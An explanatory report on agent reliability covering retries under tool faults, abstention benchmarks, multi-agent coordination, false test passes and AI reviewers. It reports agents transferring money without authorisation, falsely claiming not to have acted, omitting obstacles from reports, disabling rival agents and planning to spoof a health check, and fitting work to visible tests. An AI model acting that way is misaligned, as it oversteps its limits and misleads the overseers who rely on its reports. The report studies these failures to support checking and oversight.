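An agent can send the price notice twice even if it writes the email and uses the service correctly. The service may send the first copy but lose its connection before the confirmation reaches the agent. The agent then gets a timeout, assumes the email wasn't sent and tries again.

Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, call a tool atomic if its response always matches what it did. Many real tools are not atomic, and the study covers four ways in which they can mislead an agent:

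- The action goes through, but the agent gets a timeout.
- The action goes through, but a check made immediately afterwards still returns the old data, because some databases take time to update every copy.
- Only part of the action goes through, possibly with a response that reports success.
- Another person or program has changed the record since the agent last read it, so the action fails.

The proposed remedy is a layer of software between the agent and its tools. When a response is ambiguous, the software waits briefly and then tests the postcondition, for example by looking for the email in the outbox. It reports success if the email is there and sends it again if the email is clearly missing. If the result is uncertain, it waits and looks again. Each request also carries an idempotency key, a label that lets the receiving service recognise a repeat and ignore it. The software computes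 the key partly from the request's content, so if the agent reworded the email before trying again, the key would change and the service would treat the email as new.

Mansoor and colleagues tried this in a simulator with two tasks. In one, the agent had to create a customer record, activate it and send a single welcome message. In the other, it had to record an invoice. At the high fault level, 35% of actions were at risk of a timeout, and the other faults were also common. Google's Gemini Flash-Lite, a small model, attempted each task 25 times under each condition.

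| Task and fault level | Success, immediate retry | Success, check first | Duplicates, immediate retry | Duplicates, check first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, low | 92% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Customer, medium | 84% | 100% | 44% | 16% |
| Customer, high | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% |
| Invoice, low | 100% | 100% | 32% | 0% |
| Invoice, medium | 96% | 96% | 52% | 16% |
| Invoice, high | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% |

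The invoice results show that end-state checks can miss duplicated actions. At the high fault level, agents that retried immediately succeeded in 96% of the 25 runs and duplicated an action in 76%, so at least 18 runs counted as successes despite a duplicate. The postcondition that Mansoor and colleagues give for this task requires a row with the right invoice number and amount, so two identical rows also satisfy it. A postcondition that required exactly one such row would have caught a duplicated row.

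In a separate comparison on the customer task, agents that retried immediately succeeded about 58% of the time, compared with about 72% for agents that checked first and retried if necessary, and about 80% for agents that checked but never retried. The last two results are close, but a retry gives a faulty tool another chance to go wrong. For an action as hard to undo as a mass email, it may be better for the agent to check once and then ask a person.

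The study shows how much damage immediate retries can do when tools are unreliable, and that a few lines of software outside the model can prevent most of it. It doesn't show how often current agents retry without checking, because the researchers instructed the comparison agents to do so. It also used only two tasks, with handwritten checks.

### Carrying on when there is reason to stop

Sometimes a tool reports a problem accurately and the agent goes ahead anyway. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures this with 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair are the same except for one change in the second that makes it wrong to proceed, such as a missing detail in the request or a failed tool. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it completes the first task and stops or asks a question in the second, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

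The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right, almost the same as Claude Opus 4.7. The hardest of the eight categories was conflicting evidence, where the average was 28%. In one of these tasks, the agent had to confirm that a set of slides was the approved 2024 draft of a law and then write a briefing from it. The file's properties gave the year as 2024, but the official register gave 2025. Agents often wrote the briefing despite this mismatch, which is the kind that a coordination failure leaves behind.

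Agents coped better with broken tools, but results varied widely. GPT-5.5 got 76% of those pairs right and Gemini 3.1 Pro 49%. Some agents quietly worked around the obstacle. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 could not use the verification tool that the task required, so it used another. In a different case, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 acknowledged that the verification tool was missing and then transferred $500 without authorisation. Seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other.

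An operator could have found most of these failures in the trace. Where the reason to stop emerged during the work, 74% of the failing agents had already received it in a tool result. The final message was less reliable, since in 115 runs (2.6% of those in which the agent should have stopped) the agent took the action and then claimed it had not. Checking the tool calls exposed 98 of these false claims. A judge reading only the final messages would have accepted all 98.

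Reports can also mislead by leaving things out. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra. In two tests, however, the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions.

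An operator can find the overclaiming that Tosato measured by comparing each statement in the report with the trace, but this comparison will miss obstacles that the report omits. To find those, the operator has to start from each error or missing file in the trace and check whether the report mentions it. Software can help with this check by listing every tool call that returned an error.

### Agents that share code, budgets and calendars

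More agents help most when their tasks are separate. Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 open-source projects for security flaws, a task in which a flaw missed by one agent did not spoil another's work. The agents shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings. Using Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws with 27 million tokens, while agents working independently found 21 with 6.5 million. About half of the group's findings were in code the independent agents had not been told to search. In the code that both searched, the two methods were about equally efficient.

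Building software together was harder. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to create a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours, using a forum and a shared code repository. It measured the share of pull requests the agents merged and how much of the code in a typical agent's files came from other agents. As the groups grew, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 merged a much smaller share of their pull requests. With 80 agents, they opened 876 and 980 but merged few, because the changes often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 had both a high merge rate and substantial code sharing between agents.

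All the games were confusing and hard to learn, and none ran at a speed that suited people. The merge rate improved greatly from Opus 4.6 to Sonnet 5, but an operator who monitored only that rate would have missed that the game was still not worth playing.

Copies of one model also tend to make the same choices. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of the code the same name. The results were worse when Anthropic gave three copies conflicting orders, telling each to convert the same program to a different programming language without telling them about each other. They disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly found and shut down rival programs. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to make its program identify itself as a rival's in its health check, the automatic status report that shows whether a program is running, so that the rival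 would leave it alone. An operator who relied on that health check would have been wrong about which program was running.

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied a more ordinary conflict, in which agents serving different people all need the same limited resource. They compared two arrangements, a single coordinator serving everyone and a team of agents that could message each other, using 77 scenarios in four settings. They plan to release 74 of these scenarios as a benchmark called MAMUBench. The models could handle each request on its own, so the differences should mostly reflect coordination. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5. The first two rows are percentages of the best achievable outcome. The clinic row is the percentage of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without the displaced patient losing theirs.

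| What the agents share | Coordinator | Team | What helped the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | 64% | 30% | A lead agent told to create the most value |
| A deadline for merging code | 92% | 81% | A shared priority order |
| A clinic's calendar | 84.3% | 70.5% | Firmer rules for booking urgent patients |
| A group order or booking | About twice the team's rate of honouring a request | | No checkout until the agent has read its messages |

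The teams failed for different reasons. In the computing budget task, no agent took charge of deciding which jobs mattered most, and many agents in large teams did nothing. When teams of Sonnet 5 grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. Adding a lead agent with instructions to rank jobs by value raised the Claude teams' results above the coordinator's in teams of four and eight, but not in the largest teams. In the code deadline task, Opus 5 agents did well without a lead once they all knew the release manager's priorities.

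In the clinic, the Opus 5 team sometimes failed to book a patient in time when the patient's details arrived over several calls. In 80% of these failures, some agent had all the relevant facts by the end, so missing information was often not the problem. The agents tended to offer a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. The team's success rate rose to 95% when the agents had firm rules against this and instructions to act on what they heard from other callers. The coordinator's rate was 84%, but it didn't have the new rules, so the comparison doesn't prove that a team is better.

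More communication did not always help either. Opus 5 teams in the clinic did better without direct messages, relying on the shared patient notes and calendar. For group orders, the main difficulty was timing. One person might ask for only a side dish. In at least 94% of team runs that reached checkout, the agent placing the order had been sent that request beforehand, but the message had entered its context window before checkout in only 47% to 67%. Saltzer and colleagues' point about delivery receipts applies here, since a record that a message was sent does not show whether the recipient used it.

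Giving one agent sole control of the checkout worked no better than rerunning a failed order. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages worked much better. In reruns of failed orders, Opus 5 teams honoured the request 73% of the time with the block and 46% without it. A similar block is easy to add before any step that is hard to reverse. In the price change, the email tool could block the notice while the agent had unread messages about the price.

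### How researchers classify the failures

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) introduced MAST, the best-known list of failures in groups of agents. They derived it from a close reading of 150 traces, then applied it to more than 1,600 from seven software frameworks. Its 14 types of failure fall into three classes: poor system design, agents working at cross purposes, and missing or inadequate checks of the result. The agents ran on GPT-4, Claude 3 and other models of that period, so the failure frequencies are now mostly of historical interest.

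MAST's failure types have held up better than the frequencies, although some apply only to certain arrangements of agents. The types include agents losing the conversation history or ignoring what another agent has told them. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) covers agents that each keep private records, and finds that a few of MAST's types, such as losing a shared history, can't occur among them. It adds others, including a group never discovering that one of its members could have done the job.

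Specialised agents also fail when delegating tasks to each other. In *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026), a test based on company workflows, some agents never handed over the task, while others handed it over too early or without information the next agent needed. One agent requested quality testing of a code branch before creating the branch, so the testing failed. Checking at the handoff that the branch existed could have caught this.

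In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) examined 3,211 debates in which groups of agents discussed a question over several rounds and reached a wrong answer. They sorted the errors into six classes, covering reasoning, communication, consensus, recovery, coordination, and the use of tools and evidence. Agents failed to recover from an error in 95% of these debates and had problems reaching consensus in 83%.

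The comparison with 500 successful debates is more informative than the 95% figure, because a debate that ends wrongly has by definition failed to recover from something. Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates, at 35%, so the agents in successful debates did not start with better reasoning. Failures to recover appeared in 37% of successful debates and 94% of the failed ones in the comparison. The largest difference was in how often agents kept a wrong interpretation of the question after someone had corrected it, at 8% of successful debates and 60% of failed ones.

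Across six sets of questions, the first majority was wrong in about 61% of debates. Debate led about a third of those groups to the right answer, but about 9% of the groups that began with a correct majority ended up wrong. Increasing the number of agents from three to seven made no significant difference to the failure rate, but giving them access to source documents cut it from 75% to 36% on two sets of questions. Pitre and colleagues used mostly small open models and did not study agents that work through files or outside systems. Their result still suggests that an operator who can afford either four more reviewers or access to the original records should choose the records.

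### Whether stronger models remove these failures

Newer models are much better at some of this. Mythos 5 groups far outperformed other Claude models in the hidden profile test, and Sonnet 5 agents merged shared code that Opus 4.6 agents abandoned. In the conflict over programming languages, 98% of Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended by force or never ended. Large groups of agents working together can also do outstanding work, such as OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof.

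The gap between a team and a single agent can persist with stronger models, because they also make better use of having everything in one place. With the shared computing budget, a Sonnet 5 team earned 12% of the possible value and an Opus 5 team earned 30%. But the coordinator's result improved by more, so the gap between coordinator and team grew from 20 points with Sonnet 5 to 34 with Opus 5. The Opus 5 team still achieved a larger share of its coordinator's result, 47% compared with 38% for the Sonnet 5 team.

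Models have improved less consistently at stopping when they should. Liu and colleagues found that the Claude and Gemini models got better at this from one generation to the next, while the GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at completing tasks but worse at stopping. The omissions in GPT-6.2's reports are a more recent example of a new model doing worse on one behaviour. Operators therefore need to repeat their old checks when they upgrade to a new model, even if it scores higher overall.

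Cemri and colleagues, quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), expected that better models would not be enough, because even an organisation of capable people can fail if it is badly structured. In *Worse Together*, a lead agent or a shared priority order greatly improved teams without any change of model, which supports their view. In the game experiment, however, assigning roles or putting one agent in charge as chief executive made little difference, while changing the model greatly affected how well the agents merged their work. The most likely explanation is that a rule or a leader helps when agents could do the work but nobody has decided what comes first, whereas resolving hundreds of conflicting code changes also takes skill.

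Planning experiments suggest that outside checks can greatly improve the results of stronger models. *Beyond the Leaderboard* describes a travel-planning test in which GPT-4 often met individual requirements but met all of them only 0.6% of the time. Stronger reasoning models raised this to about 10%, and combining such models with separate checking programs raised it to about 65%. These models are old, and current ones would probably need less help.

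Some failures depend on information that no model has. A timeout looks the same whether or not the email was sent, so a better model can help only by remembering to check more reliably. If the email service has no readable outbox and does not recognise repeated requests, the agent cannot check. An operator sending a notice to 5,000 subscribers would therefore benefit more from changing the email service than the model.

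## Experiments on tests: when work passes and is still wrong

An automatic test is a program that checks an agent's work and returns a pass or a fail. It uses so few resources that an operator can run it after every change. But a test covers only what its author thought to include, so wrong work can pass. Researchers have measured how often this happens, mostly in software, where automatic tests are most common. They have also found that many tests reject correct work.

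### Five kinds of automatic test

A unit test runs one small part of a program by itself and compares the output with a known answer. For the price change, a unit test might check that the billing program's price function returns £24 for a monthly subscriber on 15 March. Unit tests are quick, and a failure points to the faulty part. But they catch few coordination failures, because whoever writes the test supplies everything that would normally come from elsewhere. If the billing program works in pence, the test writer will give the function 2,400 and it will correctly return £24. The test will pass even if the agent has written 24 in the real billing file and customers are about to pay 24p.

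An integration test runs several parts together. For example, it might run the real billing program with the real configuration file in a copy of the firm's systems, then check the resulting invoice. Such a test exposes mismatched units, missing files and parts that handle dates differently. It covers only the connections it uses, so a test that runs from the database to the invoice will miss a wrong date in the customer notice.

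An operator can also compare a whole database or folder with the state it should be in at the end. This catches a skipped web page, as well as changes that a short list of postconditions would miss unless its author had anticipated them, such as a duplicated invoice or a spring offer that the agent overwrote. It also raises more false alarms, because a new "last modified" time counts as a difference and two correct solutions may leave different records. The operator therefore has to list what the comparison should ignore. The comparison won't include emails that have left the system unless the test environment keeps copies.

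An operator who runs the old and new versions of a system on the same inputs doesn't have to work out every right answer, only which answers should change. Suppose 4,200 of the firm's 5,000 subscribers pay monthly, and the other 800 pay annually and renew in the summer. The two versions should produce identical invoices for February and differ on 4,200 invoices for March, each by exactly £4. If the agent has entered 1 February as the start date in the billing file, the February run will show 4,200 differences. The comparison would also reveal a student discount that vanished when the agent saved an old copy of the file, but it can't reveal an error that both versions share.

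In property-based testing, the operator states a rule that must always hold, and software generates many inputs to test it. One rule might be that no customer pays the new price before the date in the notice. The software would generate thousands of customers with different plans, joining dates and time zones, and might find one in New York whose payment falls at 11 p.m. on 28 February, when it is already 1 March in London. Another rule might be that running the update twice leaves the same prices as running it once, which would catch an agent's script that adds £4 each time. If a fault affects one input in 1,000, then 1,000 random inputs have a 63% chance of exposing it, and 5,000 have a 99.3% chance. That holds only if the generator can produce the inputs that trigger the fault, so one that never creates annual subscribers will miss any fault that affects only them.

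Any of these tests can miss stale information if its expected values are stale too. Tests should therefore read the start date from the firm's reference record each time they run.

### Code that passed its tests but not its maintainers

Much of the evidence on false passes comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks based on real problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the grading. The agent gets the report and the code from before the fix, but not the tests. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. Others, called regression tests, already pass and must still pass after the change.

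The price change needs both kinds of test. A test invoice dated 15 March should change from £20 to £24, and one dated 15 February should stay at £20. The February test would prove little by itself because it passes before the agent has done anything, but without it, the March test would still pass if the billing file started the new price a month early.

For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests. Maintainers decide what goes into a project's code. Five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025 wrote the pull requests for 95 tasks, and 265 of the 296 passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had merged in the past, and they did not know which submissions were human.

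The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, so some of their decisions reflected taste or chance. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. After this adjustment, acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below test pass rates, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the pull requests that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. The results were similar when METR counted as accepted every pull request that a maintainer judged more than 80% of the way to acceptable.

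The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some fixes didn't solve the reported problem, some solved it but broke other code, and some worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. The mix of reasons changed as models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing fixes didn't solve the reported problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than Anthropic's models.

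Only the first two reasons make a pull request a false pass in the strict sense. Badly written code that works may slow the project later, but its result is correct, so the rate of false passes must be lower than the rate of rejections. A fix that breaks other code is the clearest coordination failure of the three. The agent's own change worked, but another part of the code depended on the old behaviour and no regression test covered that dependency.

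The study's conditions differed from normal work in ways that partly offset each other. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after review. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. On the other hand, it asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which helped the models. The tasks were also small, with human fixes averaging about 17 changed lines. Current models may do better, but a fix that broke something the tests didn't cover would still pass.

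### Tests that reject correct work

If a test rejects correct work, an agent told to continue until the tests pass may waste time or even change a right answer into a wrong one.

The research group Epoch AI estimated that 5% to 10% of SWE-bench Verified tasks were flawed. OpenAI later examined the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six experienced engineers reviewing each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these, or about 82 tasks, which means at least 16% of the whole set is flawed. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required a particular implementation. In 18.8%, they checked for something that the task description didn't mention. The remaining faulty tasks had other problems.

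In one of these tasks, the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`. That name wasn't in the description, so a correct fix that used another name failed. In another, the description covered one fault in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that fixed three. The equivalent in the price change would be a test that rejects a correct web page because the agent wrote "£24.00" instead of "£24".

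METR found fewer false failures. Its maintainers reviewed 31 pull requests that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found only one task on which the tests had rejected a valid fix. With so few tasks, the true rate could be as high as about 19%. The two studies also measured different things. A test could reject correct fixes even if every fix it rejected from a particular set of models was wrong.

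OpenAI's first audit led it to recommend SWE-Bench Pro, a newer set with longer tasks. OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after a similar audit of the set's 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents reviewed these, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken (27.4% of the set). A separate review with five engineers per task put the number at 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

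Some of the broken tasks had tests that covered too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the AI-assisted review, the largest disagreement between the two. An operator who uses an AI model to inspect tests therefore has most reason to doubt the result when the model finds no gaps.

The best models had passed 80.3% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. If 30% of the tasks are broken, at most 70 of those percentage points can come from sound tasks, so the models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those passes were probably incomplete fixes, and others may have come from guessing or remembering a requirement that the description left out.

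Other benchmarks have similar problems. In *The Epoch Brief*, Stewart (2026) announced a programme of benchmark audits, and later that month Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported that Epoch had graded one benchmark as verified and three as flawed. Epoch could not judge four others because too little information about them was public.

### Right results by the wrong route

Work can also pass because the agent already knew the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one Django task, the tests required a new option called `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning showed that it remembered the option from Django's release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the tasks for up to 15 turns each. Each model could reproduce the human fix or exact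 details of the task description for some tasks, so all three must have seen some of this material in training.

An agent can also look up the answer while it works. To prevent this, Epoch cuts off network access and deletes every later entry from the project's change history, which would otherwise include the human fix, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page. An agent that copied the fix would pass every test, because the copied code is correct.

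In ordinary work, copying a correct answer may be acceptable, but other shortcuts aren't. An agent that lacks permission to change the billing file might find a colleague's saved password and use it, and every test of the end state would still pass. The operator could find the breach in the trace or the access log, but it is safer to keep the password out of the agent's reach, as Epoch does with the change history.

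Wrong work can also pass by accident. A test that searches the customer notice for "24" will pass a notice that still quotes £20 but mentions 24-hour support. Operators can find weak tests by planting errors in a copy of finished work, which programmers call mutation testing. They might change one date, delete the exemption for annual subscribers and duplicate an invoice, then see which errors the tests catch. If the tests miss six of twenty planted errors, their rate of false passes on errors of that kind is about 30%. Operators need this rate to calculate how much a pass should raise their confidence in the work.

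### Visible tests and hidden tests

An agent that can read the tests can fit its work to them, even without cheating openly by editing a test or storing the expected answers. For example, if the visible tests use invoices dated 15 February and 15 March, the agent might write a rule that charges £24 only in March. Both tests will pass, but from April every customer will wrongly be charged £20 again.

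The usual response is to hide the tests or have someone else write them. Signal65, a technology analysis firm, goes further in its benchmark for office agents. The benchmark includes 280 samples of tasks that last at least 80 rounds of tool use. Each run gets a new environment and an answer key created with it, which the agent can't access, and a program grades the result. Because each environment is new, the model can't have seen its answer key in training. An operator can get some of the same benefit from property-based tests, since even an agent that knows the rule can't know which customers the software will generate to test it.

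Hidden tests can reject good work when they enforce requirements that the agent never received, as OpenAI's audits show. The solution is to tell the agent every requirement and hide only the test cases. The agent should know that annual subscribers keep the old price until they renew, but it doesn't need to know which subscribers the tests will use.

An agent can also gradually work out what hidden tests contain if it gets a detailed error message after every failure and may try again. The operator can slow this down by returning only a pass or a fail, but that makes real faults harder for the agent to repair. It is better to give the agent one set of tests with full error messages and save a second set for the end. If the two sets are equally difficult and the finished work passes 98% of the first but only 80% of the second, the agent has probably fitted its work to the first set.

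Who writes the tests matters as much as who can read them. An agent's own tests can catch slips such as a mistyped date, but if the agent misunderstands the request, its tests will contain the same mistake. To catch a misunderstanding, someone has to write tests from the original request before reading the agent's version of it.

### A check for each subtask

Tests at the end of a job can't stop an early error from spoiling the later steps. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) describes VeriMAP, a system that writes a check for each subtask before any work begins. A planning model divides the job into subtasks, records which ones need the results of others, and gives every result a fixed name and format. It then writes the checks as short Python programs or as plain-language instructions for a model that acts as judge.

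A cheaper model carries out each subtask without seeing the overall job. If any check fails, the model receives the reasons and tries again, with a limit of three attempts in total. If it still fails, the planner reviews what happened and writes a new plan, with a limit of five rounds. In the price change, a check on the subtask that reads the start date could require a complete date that matches the reference record before any later subtask uses it.

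In the main experiment, GPT-4.1 planned and GPT-4o mini did the work. The table compares VeriMAP with a single GPT-4.1 agent that had the same tools and with two simpler teams. One team planned but did not check its results. In the other, a model judged each result against the subtask's instructions.

| Tasks | Single agent | Plan, no checks | Plan, general judge | VeriMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
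| Questions about news articles | 68.4% | 67.0% | 77.6% | 78.2% |
| Short programs | 90.2% | 78.9% | 89.0% | 93.9% |
| Harder programs | 36.5% | 28.4% | 28.4% | 40.5% |
| School mathematics | 91.8% | 57.2% | 87.0% | 93.6% |
| Competition mathematics | 40.8% | 21.4% | 29.0% | 41.2% |

Dividing the work without checking it lowered scores in every row, most of all in school mathematics. VeriMAP more than recovered the loss, although the weaker model did most of its work. Its lead over the single agent was only 0.4 points in competition mathematics, and its four-point lead on harder programs represents about three of 74 tasks. The results also depended on the planner. With OpenAI's o3 as planner, VeriMAP beat a single o3 agent by 9.8 points in competition mathematics, but with Claude Sonnet 4 it scored 64.6% on the news questions, compared with 84.4% for a single Claude agent.

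On one competition problem, VeriMAP's handoff check caught an error that the general judge missed. The problem asked which value of x never solves an equation, whatever the value of a. The working model answered both 2 and −2, but −2 solves the equation for every a. The general judge had only the previous step's result, in which both values looked right, and accepted the answer. VeriMAP's check also had the original equation from the first step, and it rejected −2. The model then corrected its answer.

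Even so, many errors got through. Xu and colleagues report the rates of false passes and false failures, apparently as shares of all tasks. On the harder programming tasks, the general judge wrongly passed 71.6%. The agents using that judge solved 28.4%, so it must have accepted practically every wrong program. VeriMAP's checks were stricter but still unreliable, wrongly passing 23% and wrongly failing 21.6%. In competition mathematics, VeriMAP got 58.8% of the answers wrong, and its checks passed wrong answers on 55.4% of the tasks. Retrying contributes to this, because the system tries again when its checks reject an answer and stops when they accept one, even if it is wrong.

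### Repairing only some handoffs

Su, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *BRIDGE* that when checks find facts missing at handoffs, always supplying them may be worse than doing nothing.

BRIDGE is a program that monitors messages between agents. It starts with a list of the facts the job requires and which agent should produce and receive each one. As the agents work, it keeps a graph of where each fact came from, where it went and whether any agent used it. It looks for facts that never appeared, went to the wrong agent, or arrived but had no effect on what the recipient did. In the price change, it might find that one agent received the exemption for annual subscribers but left it out of its message to the agent writing the notice.

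BRIDGE can then ask the original agent for the fact, insert it into the next message, or make one of a few other repairs. It first consults the results of earlier trials, in which Su and colleagues planted a communication fault and ran the job to the end both with and without the repair. The score for a repair is:

share helped − 0.25 × share unchanged − 2 × share harmed − 0.25 × cost

BRIDGE considers a repair only if its score is above zero and it did harm in no more than 5% of at least five trials. With DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, inserting a fact helped in 12 of 25 trials and harmed none. With a standard cost of 1, its score was 0.48 − 0.13 − 0.25 = 0.10, so it qualified. Asking another agent for a fact helped in only 8 of 52 trials and scored −0.31. After making a repair, BRIDGE checks whether the fact reached its destination. If it didn't, BRIDGE discards the new message and sends the original.

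The experiments used two sets of team tasks. SILO-BENCH requires agents to combine information they hold separately, and TeamBench gives them different roles in a shared workflow. The table shows the share of tasks the teams completed in full.

| Tasks and model | No repairs | VeriMAP | BRIDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SILO-BENCH, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 63.3% | 61.1% | 75.6% |
| SILO-BENCH, GPT-5.6-Terra | 68.9% | 68.9% | 77.8% |
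| TeamBench, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 48.9% | 51.1% | 60.0% |
| TeamBench, GPT-5.6-Terra | 46.7% | 47.8% | 52.2% |

Three other methods (asking for clarification, having agents revise their messages, and summarising information from several agents) also did worse than BRIDGE in all four comparisons. BRIDGE increased token use by only 2% on SILO-BENCH with GPT-5.6-Terra, and by about 5% on TeamBench. VeriMAP's weak results call for some caution, because Su and colleagues ran this competing system on tasks that its designers hadn't used.

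On SILO-BENCH with DeepSeek, the success rate was 75.6% with the full BRIDGE system and 63.3% for teams with no repairs. It fell to 56.7% when BRIDGE tried to repair every gap, and also when BRIDGE no longer checked its repairs before sending them. Chance could explain the difference between 56.7% and 63.3%, but the drop from 75.6% is much larger. Replacing the graph with a simple checklist gave 68.9%, and letting a language model decide when to intervene gave 70%. Most gaps were harmless, and 87.5% of the repairs that BRIDGE declined to make would not have changed the outcome.

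The trials behind these decisions were small. For GPT-5.6-Terra, the only repair that qualified was inserting a fact that an agent had received but not used, and it qualified because it succeeded in four of six trials. The results don't carry over between models, so an operator would have to repeat the trials after changing models. BRIDGE can take back only a message that it hasn't yet sent, so it can't undo a database change or recall an email to 5,000 subscribers.

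A firm can use the main idea without the software. For the price change, it could list the price, the start date and the exempt customers, and record which step produces each fact and which steps must use it. A missing exemption would be a good reason to stop the work, but a missing remark about the layout of the finance spreadsheet probably wouldn't.

### Work that tests cannot grade

Tests work well when someone can define the correct result exactly. For much office work, the only realistic standard is whether a client or employer would accept the result. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes one such measure, the Remote Labor Index, in which people compare an agent's work on freelance projects with a paid professional's. Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the index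 began.

According to Mantell and Stewart, Epoch AI held six models to the standards it sets for its employees. It gave them 11 tasks from its daily work in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt with no human help.

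*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports the October results. Graders used a rubric listing the requirements they would apply to an employee's work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting an average of 65% of the requirements, but Epoch would still have rejected or revised the work on every task. The models did better on well-defined tasks such as coding than on open-ended ones such as designing experiments and interpreting results. The requirements they met may also have been the easier ones, so a person could have more than a third of the work left to do. Epoch had removed one simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably, and now partly automates that step.

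One of the errors would have been hard for an automatic test to catch. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set their output limit too low, and 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A test of the arithmetic would have confirmed the 22%. To find the mistake, a checker would have had to connect the conclusion to the output limit set at the start of the experiment, for example by counting how many failed runs had reached it.

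In November, Hong (2026) tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Again, none met the employee standard, not even the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) had reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 set a record on that index with a score of 174.

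Epoch's tests cover only a few tasks at one organisation, but they are reason enough not to judge a model by its benchmark scores alone. A firm would get a better guide by giving each model a few jobs the firm has already finished and having staff grade the results by hand.

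## Experiments on reviewers: models and people checking agents' work

Staff can grade finished work by hand, and many operators use a second AI model as a cheaper reviewer. Either reviewer is useful only if it notices the mistakes. Researchers have tested both on work with known errors.

The catch rate is the share of wrong work, or of individual errors, that a reviewer finds. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct work that the reviewer rejects. Neither rate alone shows how good a reviewer is, because a reviewer that rejects everything catches every error.

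### Models judging finished work

Current models miss few bugs when they review a short program against its full written requirement. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, on correct and buggy programs in Python and Java. The models accepted about 1% of the buggy programs and rejected 3.7% of the correct ones. When also asked for an explanation and a fix, the models caught about as many bugs but rejected 5.9% of the correct programs.

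The share of alarms that are false also depends on how common bugs are. If only one program in 100 is buggy, reviewers that give only a verdict will raise nearly four false alarms for every buggy program they catch.

Asking reviewers for a fix adds false alarms, but it also saves work. When the models correctly rejected a program, their fix passed the task's tests 93% of the time, or 85% where the tests were strongest. But when they rejected a correct program, their fix sometimes broke it. An operator should test a reviewer's fix before applying it, even if the explanation is convincing.

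Farrag repeated an earlier study by Jin and Chen, whose models had wrongly rejected an average of about 61% of correct programs when asked to explain and fix them. By the same scoring, Farrag's models rejected about 20%. Much of the remaining difference came from errors in the answer key. The software that came with one set of programs never ran its tests, and 79 programs that had passed Farrag's first audit later turned out to have defects. An operator who tests a reviewer on old work should look into the apparent false alarms, because some may be real errors that earlier checks missed.

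False alarm rates also vary widely between models. Farrag cites a study of computer-chip designs in which twelve current models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct designs. Eleven of the models missed at most 3.5% of the faulty ones.

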